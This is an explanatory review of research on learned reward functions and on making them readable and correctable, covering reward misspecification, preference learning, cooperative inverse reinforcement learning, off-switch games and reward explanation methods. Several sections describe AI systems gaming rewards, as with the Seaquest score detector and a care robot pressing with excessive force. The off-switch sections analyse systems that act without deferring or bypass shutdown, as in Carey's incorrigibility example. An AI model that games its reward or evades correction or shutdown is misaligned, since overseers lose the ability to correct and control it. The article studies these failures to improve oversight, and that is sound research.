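# Making learned AI objectives readable and correctable by the people they serve

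## What is a learned objective, and how does it go wrong?

A learned objective is a goal that an AI system acquires through training or interaction with people, rather than one that somebody wrote by hand. Household robots, recommendation feeds and chatbots can all have learned objectives. The people they serve rarely see these objectives, and often discover them only when a system does something they dislike. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and human-computer interaction have therefore built systems that show people the objective the system has inferred, and how uncertain it is, so that people can correct it.

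Most of this work describes an objective as a reward function, a rule that gives a score to a situation or a course of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning built on this idea, a program (the "agent") tries things out and adjusts its behaviour until it collects as much reward as it can. Often the rule is a weighted sum. A feature is one measurable aspect of behaviour, such as distance to a laptop, and its weight is how much it counts. With two features the reward is

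R = w1·f1 + w2·f2

where f1 and f2 are the features and w1 and w2 their weights.

### A robot carrying coffee

A robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop is close to a standard test case in this field. Suppose f1 measures how upright the cup stays and f2 measures how far it stays from the laptop, each from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The person's true weights on f1 and f2 are 0.6 and 0.4, but the robot has learned 0.95 and 0.05 (numbers invented for illustration). Route A keeps the cup more upright but passes close to the laptop. Route B tilts the cup a little more but stays well away from the laptop.

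| | Uprightness | Distance from laptop | Score with the person's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.865 |
| Route B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.795 |

The person wants B, but the robot correctly maximises its reward function by taking A. That reward function is a misspecified objective, meaning one that differs from what the person wants.

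The repair doesn't have to be exact, either. If the two weights always add up to 1, the robot switches to route B once the laptop's weight passes one sixth, or about 0.17. A robot that had learned a weight of 0.2 for the laptop, half the right value, would still choose the same route as the person here. Its error would stay hidden until it faced a pair of routes where the difference changed its choice.

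### Why not write the weights down?

An engineer could type in 0.6 and 0.4. However, Booth (2024) reported in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, an MIT doctoral thesis, that experts often write reward functions that fail to encode what they intend, "even in a trivial setting".

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people an hour each with a small grid game. Food sits in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, thirst returns at random, and the aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have used a correct answer that gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for the rest.

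Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted numbers under which the best-scoring behaviour was not the task. Of the reward functions, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, a 1, the worst state, being both, a −1, and being hungry but not thirsty a 0.3. These numbers may be defensible as grades for single moments, but the agent adds up its reward over the whole game, so the best it can do is stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 at every step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants graded each situation on its own in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

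The bar for "expert" was low, since a course covering reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, and seven of the 30 were undergraduates. The study also used only one game. Still, the experts had only four numbers to set, and practitioners work on larger tasks in much the same way. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reported that trial and error was also used in all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process.

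Language models now do some of this drafting. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods in which a language model writes the reward as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code in light of the result. Most of these rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. Nor does a high score settle whether the behaviour is what anyone wanted. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained agents scored above 75% on the benchmark's own hand-written reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. (The raters were just two of the study's authors, though it is hard to imagine a larger panel approving of the scratching.)

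*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way to cope with this. The agent treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, written with certain situations in mind, and infers the true objective from it. On this view, a written reward has no special standing over other evidence, such as what people do, choose and say.

### Learning the weights from people

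Reward learning means inferring a reward function from evidence of this kind. Two sources dominate. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, perhaps by guiding the robot's arm by hand. In a preference query, the person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers both:

P(choice) = exp(β·R(choice)) / sum of exp(β·R(option)) over all the options

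People tend to choose the option they value more, but they sometimes make mistakes, especially when they value the options almost equally. The number β (beta) represents how reliable the person is. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come to choose the best option almost every time. Researchers call someone who chooses this way "noisily rational".

For a preference query, the options are the two behaviours on the screen. For a demonstration, they are all the routes the person could have shown. Nobody writes this set down, and the learner can get it wrong. Jeon and colleagues interpret other behaviour the same way, by asking what else the person might have done. Somebody who hits the off switch could have let the robot carry on, so the robot can infer that its plan scored badly.

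The robot uses the formula to infer the person's weights from their choices. It starts with some degree of belief in every possible pair of weights, and after each choice it shifts belief towards the pairs that make that choice more likely. In the example of routes A and B, with β set at 10, a person with the true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 picks B about 80% of the time. A person with the wrong weights of 0.95 and 0.05 would pick it about 33% of the time. One choice of B therefore multiplies the odds of the true pair over the wrong pair by about 2.4, and five independent choices of that strength multiply them by about 80.

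However, one question can teach the robot a limited amount. If a perfectly reliable person picks B, the robot learns only that the laptop's weight is above one sixth, and asking about the same two routes again would add nothing. To learn more, the robot needs to ask about different routes, chosen so that either answer would rule out some of the remaining possibilities.

Chatbot developers also use the comparison version of this formula, but with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The trained network, called a reward model, scores a language model's answers. It contains no short list of named features to inspect.

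### Three faults with different repairs

The robot's 0.05 could have come about in more than one way, and the remedy depends on the history.

The error may simply be a wrong weight, which the robot inferred from the person's evidence about the laptop. This happens easily because a single human act changes many features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The same drag moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, so the robot can fit the correction but attribute it to the wrong feature. The researchers then tested a scene with a harmless cup beside the laptop. The models trained only on robot movements all marked the area around both objects, and none learned that the laptop was the thing to avoid. One of the models did identify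 the laptop when it was trained on examples in which the laptop moved and the robot's motion stayed fixed.

Or the laptop may be an underspecified feature, meaning that it matters to the person but their teaching gave little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from this situation. Someone demonstrating the task concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the arm passes the laptop at many different distances. A standard learner infers from this inconsistency that the person is indifferent to the laptop. Merker and colleagues change the choice formula so that each feature has its own β, which represents how much care the demonstrator gave it. Each feature's weight is always multiplied by its β, so demonstrations alone cannot show whether the person does not mind about the laptop or was not attending to it.

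In the coffee example, a person might have true weights of 0.6 for uprightness and 0.4 for laptop distance, but give laptop distance about a thirteenth as much care when demonstrating. A learner that assumes equal care would infer weights of 0.95 and 0.05. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make the robot more confident in the wrong weights. It needs to find out which features the person neglected, using clues such as wide variation across demonstrations, and then ask about them.

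A feature can also be missing from the model. Suppose the person also wants the cup kept away from their own body. The robot has no term for this distance, so no setting of its two weights can account for it. Worse, the robot may explain the person's behaviour using the terms it does have. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, asked 12 people to guide a robot arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. The robot had features only for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Some of the routes also happened to stay far from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop.

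In another of their examples, the same thing happened when a person pushed on the arm to keep a mug upright. The robot had no feature for uprightness, so a standard learner changed its weight on table distance, and the robot began to oscillate. Bobu and colleagues' method estimates how well the known features explain each push and largely disregards pushes that those features explain badly. This prevents much of the damage but does not teach the robot about uprightness. The method also failed to detect the laptop mix-up, because the laptop explained those routes quite well.

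Someone has to add the missing feature, and describing it in words may be the easiest way. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to turn a complaint such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" into a new feature. It also addresses two related problems: irrelevant features and features defined at the wrong level of generality. For example, a robot might avoid the laptop but drip coffee on a phone because its feature covers only laptops, not electronics in general.

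### Readable and correctable

A learned objective is readable if it is shown in a form that lets a person tell what the system will favour. It is correctable if it changes as intended when a person objects to it. A system can easily have either property without the other.

Bobu and colleagues' robot was correctable, at least for features it had, but not readable. In their user study, people pushed down on an arm that carried a cup too high above the table, and it learned to carry the cup lower. The robot never displayed its weights, so people had to watch what it did next to learn what their push had taught it.

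In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined neural networks that had learned to predict reward in Atari video games. They blurred one patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the patch that mattered most consistently was the score display. The network could predict reward by detecting changes in the score, without learning much about the game. Erasing the score from the screen made its predictions far noisier, which supports this interpretation. Blurring lets a person find out what the network responds to, but changing the objective would take new training data, such as screens with the score removed.

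Showing people the weights and letting them edit each one may not be enough to make an objective readable and correctable. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, who tuned eight visible weights for a simulated moon lander to match another expert's preferences. Five of them could see the total reward their weights gave to each example landing, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a single number for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. The groups were tiny and the results within them varied a lot. Even with the extra number, these specialists made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 without it. The coffee example suggests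 why a weight alone is a poor guide, since the owner can't tell from a laptop weight of 0.05 that 0.17 would have been enough.

Researchers have taken three approaches to the problem. Interface researchers look for better ways to display a learned objective and let people change it, such as the agreement score that Muslimani and colleagues added. Interpretability tools, such as the blurring test on *Seaquest*, show what a trained model responds to. Value-learning methods change the learning itself so that the system asks for information it lacks. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to choose between two routes that differ in that feature.

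## Why would a machine tell people what it thinks they want?

A robot that has inferred a person's objective can tell the person its guess or simply act on it. Telling them takes up their time, and is unnecessary if the guess is good enough. The argument for telling them starts from a model in which the robot aims only to serve the person's objective but does not know what it is.

### A reward that only the person can see

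*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this model as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, while the robot knows only how likely each possible one is. They act in the same world, see each other's actions and receive the same score, set by the human's reward function.

Reward learning from demonstrations, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, usually treats the person as an expert who does the task efficiently and ignores the robot. But someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, and a robot that only watches can't ask what a button does. In the cooperative game, both players share the same reward, and a better-informed robot earns more for both, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask, even without a separate bonus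 for communicating.

In a small example from the paper, a person values each paperclip at w and each staple at 1 − w. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot starts by treating every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assumes the person makes whatever is worth most to them at that moment.

Suppose w is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that w is below a half, act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Making one of each is the better choice for any w between about 0.45 and 0.55.

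Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two ways of demonstrating in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In the case they illustrate, the efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator visited both rewarding areas. Robots that learned from teaching demonstrations later lost less reward than those that learned from efficient ones. The experiment shows that teaching helps this kind of learner, but no people took part, so it doesn't show that people would teach this way.

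The theory also assumes that the human can work out exactly what the robot currently believes, which people would find hard. The human's best move depends on those beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that real people and robots can't settle on a perfectly coordinated strategy in advance.

### When should a robot let people switch it off?

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the goal is. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the cooperative game, put it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. The robot in the game can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

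Suppose the robot believes that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10 (invented numbers again). Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for someone who always judges correctly, good plans go ahead and bad ones don't, which is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

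0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting therefore beats acting as long as e is below 0.4, the robot's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that favours its plan, however confidently, should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
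|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is. If the person errs 5% of the time, a robot that is 99% confident should go ahead without asking. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But if the 99% confidence is unjustified, the same reasoning makes the robot hard to correct. A robot made to doubt everything would lose much of its value to the person.

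The robot also has to treat a press of the switch as evidence about its plan. If it expected people to press the switch at random, regardless of the plan, it would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

An explanation can lower e, the person's error rate. Someone who sees only a request to proceed may not know what they are approving, but they are more likely to spot the mistake if they also see that the plan is based on a laptop weight of 0.05. If an explanation cut the error rate from 45% to 20%, the value of waiting would rise from 1.5 to 4, and the robot that is 60% confident should wait instead of acting.

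But better information does not always lead to more deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the person and the assistant each know something the other doesn't. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or new operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

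| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but can't say which code it has, the user does best to approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

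If the assistant could say which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer when it can pass on everything it knows. Partial communication never lowers the best result the pair can achieve, but in some games the best strategy then has the assistant ask less often. Designers therefore can't assume that a short explanation will make a system defer more often, even when it makes the system more useful.

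### What if the robot's model is wrong?

All of these results assume that the robot's beliefs are sound, and in particular that it considers the true reward function possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed what can happen when this assumption fails (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning).

In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person cares about. One system in ten has a sign error in its code, so that it scores the −50 as +54. The faulty system therefore scores the risky option above the safe one whichever preference the person has. An order to stop may help it work out the person's preference, but that doesn't change its choice.

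The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. This outweighs anything the person can gain in the other cases, since no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch changes nothing if the system decides whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe option and shutting down any system that disobeys. Even then, a faulty system will bypass the point where the switch works if it finds a way. The designers can't solve this by rewarding the system for shutting down, because the working systems would then shut themselves down too.

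A sign error is an extreme case, but the same problem can arise without any bug. The robot in the previous section had no feature for distance from a person's body, so no amount of correction could teach it the right objective. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons why a system might not defer. It might not value learning, and it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how well calibrated the system's beliefs are and what else it can learn from.

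One reply is to build systems that represent their uncertainty properly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this by proving that, when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But uncertainty is not enough. Carey's faulty system was uncertain about the person's preferences and assigned them the right probabilities, but it was wrong about what those preferences implied.

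Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. People need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, so it makes little sense for the switch to depend on all of them. Carey also thought such a system could be described within the cooperative framework, so the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests.

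Making the objective readable would also help, because someone who saw +54 beside an outcome they dreaded could catch the error before the system acted on it. They would still need a way to stop the system without its agreement.

### Teaching a robot whose beliefs are hidden

People can also fail to correct a robot even when it considers the right goals and has no bugs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with four blocks. Two are already stacked, one on top of the other. The person adds the third and the robot adds the fourth. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

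Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure that they want the tall one. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people are just doing the task calculates that someone building the wide shape would have to make this move, while someone building the tall shape would make it half the time. Its belief in the wide shape rises only from 20% to 33%, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side and still completed the tall shape. Neither move gets the person the wide shape whenever this robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall one.

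Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put their block on top, since that move fits only the tall shape, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape. The person can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first, and signalling doesn't hinder the building because both moves are also useful steps in it. The proof covers only tasks where each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't hinder the work. The tests were computer calculations, with no human builders.

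This robot relies on people to teach deliberately. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape and nobody is trying to teach. The robot that takes moves at face value always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac's robot misreads half of the people who want the tall shape, so it is right only 60% of the time. With people who teach deliberately, it is always right. Lazarski and Fisac reply to this kind of criticism that their robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, even when its model of them is inaccurate. That seems a fair trade if people know how the robot will interpret a block at the side, but they can't be expected to guess its interpretation.

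To teach a machine well, a person has to keep track of what the machine has learned about the reward. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that this may be difficult or even intractable for people, so they propose that the machine report its current understanding. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) named this approach. Sanneman's (2023) doctoral thesis, also called *Transparent Value Alignment*, describes it as two-way communication in which the person teaches, the machine infers, and explanations of what it has inferred guide the next round of teaching.

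Watching the coffee robot is a poor substitute for being told its weights. The robot takes route A, close to the laptop, whenever its laptop weight is below about 0.17. Suppose the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop and the weight rises from 0.05 to 0.15. On the next trip the robot takes route A again, so the owner would reasonably think the push achieved nothing, even though it moved the weight most of the way to 0.17. If the robot reported its weights before and after the push, the owner would know that a little more teaching could be enough. They would also know that the robot already gives weight to keeping the cup upright, and could stop demonstrating that.

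A report that the first block-building robot was 80% sure of the tall shape would not help a person who could reply only by placing a block. They would need another way to answer, such as telling the robot which shape they wanted. Reading a report also takes effort, and Sanneman found in experiments that more complete explanations tend to increase workload.

### When the person is wrong about the robot

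In the work described so far, the person knows what they want and the robot has to find out. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) start instead from the person's false beliefs about the robot and its surroundings. A user writes a reward function that would produce the right behaviour in the world as they understand it. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the reward misspecified if any of the robot's best plans under it would break one of the user's expectations, such as that the robot will reach or avoid a certain place.

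In one example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user is mistaken about which is which. A reward function that looks correct to the user will therefore make the agent press the unsafe switch. No reward function can both look correct to the user and make the agent press the safe switch, so a search for the user's one "true" reward function, as in *Inverse Reward Design*, can't succeed here.

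The proof depends on rewards being given for pressing switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a similar remedy, in which the system recovers the outcomes the user expected and carries those over to the real world.

Their algorithm takes the user's reward function and a model of the user's beliefs, and works out the best plans in the world as the user imagines it. Places that all of these plans visit might be goals, while those that none visit might be forbidden or might never have occurred to the user. The robot then looks for a real plan that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden places. If it can't find one, it asks about the places that cause the conflict, such as "do I need to avoid s?", where s is one of those places.

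On five kinds of grid world, Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the kind of world and its size, with the highest average on a grid of 121 squares. The algorithm is guaranteed to break no expectations, while a simplified version of *Inverse Reward Design*, which asked no questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 on average. The test conditions were generous, however, because the algorithm had an exact model of the user's false beliefs and a program answered every question correctly.

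False beliefs also affect the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. For example, two people who care equally about a laptop might compare a robot arm's short route past it with a long detour. One thinks the arm is steady and picks the short route, while the other thinks it shakes and picks the detour. A standard learner would assign the laptop a different weight for each person.

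*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) examines how people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a study with people, these beliefs significantly affected the preferences participants gave, and simple interventions could change the beliefs. The paper also derives a limit on how much worse the trained agent can be, which depends on the gap between what people believe about the agent and what it would be best for them to believe. In simulations, it was often a mistake to assume that the agent would always act optimally. These results give developers a reason to tell people what a system can do, as well as what its objective is.

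*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead leaves people's beliefs as they are and accounts for them when interpreting feedback. In the laptop example, the learner would have to know that the second person thinks the arm shakes. The paper is purely theoretical. It acknowledges that nobody can model such beliefs precisely, and looks for looser models broad enough to include the true one. Modelling beliefs spares people from reading explanations, but it brings back Carey's problem, because a learner with a wrong model of what people believe will misread their corrections.

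In their proposal for coadaptive value alignment, Chaudhuri, Stone and Biswas argue that people's expectations and values keep changing in response to what an agent does. If a robot carries coffee past its owner's laptop for a month without spilling any, the owner may worry less about the laptop. The weight the robot puts on avoiding the laptop, if it was too low at the start, could then end up about right.

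## How can a learned objective be put in a form people can read?

The coffee robot could print its objective as two weights. Many systems have far more than two features, and a neural network may have none that its owner would recognise. In 2021 Sanneman and Shah divided the ways of explaining a reward into two families. The first shows people all the features and weights, a subset of them, or groups of features merged into broader concepts. The second shows behaviour through example runs, clips of important moments, or choices with the reward broken into its components.

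The table applies all six to the robot that learned weights of 0.95 for uprightness and 0.05 for distance from the laptop.

| What people see | For the coffee robot | What its owner could miss |
|---|---|---|
| All features and weights | Uprightness 0.95, laptop distance 0.05 | Which routes these weights lead to |
| Only the largest weights | Uprightness 0.95 | That the laptop has a weight at all |
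| Broader concepts | Care with the drink 0.95, care with belongings 0.05 | Which belongings the robot can recognise |
| Example runs | A film of route A | Why the arm passes so close to the laptop |
| Important moments | Clips of the cup close to tipping | The moment when the arm passes the laptop |
| Reward by component | Route A: 0.855 for uprightness, 0.010 for the laptop. Route B: 0.760 and 0.035 | How the robot would compare other routes |

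For this robot, the breakdown by component is probably the most useful. Route A is better by 0.095 on uprightness and worse by 0.025 on the laptop. The owner can see that the laptop counted, and that it would have to count nearly four times as much to change the choice.

Clips of important moments can also leave out the scenes a person most needs to see. Sanneman and Shah adopt a common definition, on which a moment matters most when the gap between the best and worst available actions is largest. But the system measures that gap with its own estimates of future reward. If it gives the laptop too little weight, a bad move near the laptop seems only slightly worse than a good one, so the summary omits that scene.

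*Know your Trajectory* (2025) proposes a newer measure for picking which runs to show, and checks each pick by altering the run to see whether the agent could have done better. In a task with a swinging two-part arm, every alteration to the run chosen by the new measure made it longer, while some alterations to the run chosen by the older gap measure made it shorter. The pattern was the same in a moon-lander task. The new measure seems better at finding runs where the agent does its task well, but that is little help to someone who doubts whether the agent has the right task.

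Recent work on neural networks has returned to broader concepts. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), the network first predicts concepts that people can read and then predicts the preference from those. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a similar design that scores a chatbot's answers separately for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The survey nevertheless calls the interpretability of reward models an open challenge. A person could learn from such a model that it favours long answers, but could not tell from the label alone what the network counts as "correct".

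Sanneman and Shah expected features and weights to work better for simple objectives, and behaviour for complicated ones. They planned to test this in experiments with people.

### Choosing examples that reveal the most

Most behaviour reveals little about the objective behind it. A self-driving car on an empty motorway stays in its lane at the speed limit whether it is aggressive or cautious.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) illustrates the problem with an agent heading for the corner of a six-cell grid that has one grey cell. The agent avoids the grey cell when it starts from one of the cells, but it would have taken the same path if grey and white cells carried the same penalty. The agent goes around the grey cell when it starts from the top right, and an observer can learn as much about the weights from that single run as from watching the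 agent start from every cell.

A robot can look for such revealing situations if it has a model of what its audience will infer. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, built this for a simulated car whose reward had five features, including distance to the other car, acceleration and turning. Their method has four steps:

1. Imagine an observer who knows the features and starts out thinking many different sets of weights equally likely.
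2. For each possible traffic situation (there were 21,216), work out what the car would do under its real weights and under each of the others.
3. Work out which sets of weights the observer would rule out, or come to doubt, after seeing what the car really does.
4. Show the situation that most increases the observer's belief in the real weights, then repeat, up to ten times.

The result depends on how exact the imagined observer is. A perfect observer needs only one example, because in the right situation every wrong set of weights would produce a path at least slightly different from the real one. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried five less exact observers. They tested all six versions on people recruited online, keeping 161 of 191 after an attention check. Participants watched the chosen examples, then picked which of four paths the car would take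 in each of six new situations and rated their confidence.

The best version assumed that people rule out a set of weights only when it predicts a path visibly far from the one they saw. People learned significantly better from it than from the perfect-observer version (p = 0.025). The number of examples made almost no difference. However, Huang and colleagues found no significant advantage for the best version over eight situations picked at random (p = 0.23).

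Looking back through the data, Huang and colleagues found a likely reason. People who had seen the car speed up and merge in front of another car, but never brake and merge behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on the braking case than people who had seen neither. The researchers then added examples until every driving strategy appeared at least once, and this version did beat the random examples (p = 0.049). That result only just passes the usual threshold, and they had not corrected it for the number of comparisons they made. It is still sensible to show the owner of the coffee robot a trip on which it stays away from the laptop as well as one on which it passes close, if the robot ever makes both.

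In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests to adapt the examples to what each person had understood. Their delivery robot loses 1 point for each action and 3 for crossing mud. It first takes two extra actions to go around some mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points. It then drives through a wider patch, where the detour would take four extra actions, which shows that the penalty is at most 4. The viewer then predicts the robot's path in a new layout. If the prediction is wrong, the viewer gets a correction, another example and another test.

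Lee and colleagues asked 206 people to predict the robot's path and measured how much reward each predicted path would have lost compared with the robot's own. The loss was 43% lower with the full loop of tests and extra examples than with examples chosen in advance (0.24 versus 0.42), although both groups had the same median number of examples and tests. Most of the gain came from the harder of two tasks. An intermediate version, with tests and corrections but no extra examples, did not differ significantly from either.

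These methods all assume that people watch behaviour and reason back to the weights instead of copying what they saw. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) offers some support for this. Of the 25 people asked to explain their predictions about a robot, 15 talked mostly about features and trade-offs, and only two relied mostly on imitation. The thesis's main idea was to have people find and correct mistakes in deliberately wrong robot behaviour, as some maths teachers do with wrong answers. This brought no significant improvement, but with only 12 to 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed one.

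The methods of Huang and Lee also assume that the viewer knows which features the objective depends on. Someone who doesn't know that the coffee robot measures distance from the laptop may see the robot take a wide detour and conclude that it was avoiding the lamp.

### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Printing the weights of a neural network doesn't help people understand the reward it has learned, but a program can plot the score the network gives each step. The plot may mislead people, because very different rewards can produce the same behaviour and the network may have learned a confusing one.

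Suppose a robot can carry coffee from the kitchen to a desk through either the hall or the study, where the laptop is. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Learned reward | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | −9 | 0 |
| Hall to desk | 16 | 0 |
| **Whole route through the hall** | **7** | **0** |
| Kitchen to study | 1 | −4 |
| Study to desk | 2 | 0 |
| **Whole route through the study** | **3** | **−4** |

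The robot goes through the hall, because 7 is more than 3, but from the learned reward the owner might think that it avoids the hall and rather likes the study. The simplified reward leads to the same choice by the same margin of 4, and the owner can now easily see that the robot chooses the hall because entering the study carries a penalty.

To get from one column to the other, give each place a number, called its potential and written Φ, and change the reward for every step as follows:

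new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

Here γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less, and the example sets it to 1 to ignore this effect. The potentials are 7 for the kitchen, 16 for the hall, 2 for the study and 0 for the desk. The reward for the step from kitchen to hall becomes −9 + 16 − 7 = 0, and the reward for the step from kitchen to study becomes 1 + 2 − 7 = −4. Along any route, the potentials of the places in between cancel out, so the total reward of every route from the kitchen to the desk falls by 7 and the ranking of the routes stays the same.

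Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, automated this search. Their program looks for the potentials that make a reward as simple as possible before anyone plots it. It can aim for a sparse reward, in which most steps score close to zero, or a smooth one, in which the score changes little from one step to the next. In the example, the sizes of the four step rewards add up to 28 before and 4 after. (A bonus of 4 for entering the hall would be just as sparse, so the owner shouldn't read much into whether the robot "dislikes" one room or "likes" the other.)

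Jenner and Gleave first tested the program on simple rewards on a 10-by-10 grid, which they had disguised by adding potentials. It recovered something close to the originals. It did less well on rewards that networks had learned from simulated comparisons and demonstrations. On the grid, these rewards still looked noisy and hard to understand after simplification. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the plots became much simpler but kept some noise.

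Jenner and Gleave argue that the leftover noise was probably a real error in what the network had learned, because the program could clean up disguised versions of the true reward. A person could therefore use the noise to tell that a learned reward is poor, but not necessarily what is wrong with it. They could also miss faults in situations that nobody plotted. The grid was small enough to show in full, but the plots for the car covered only runs by an expert driver.

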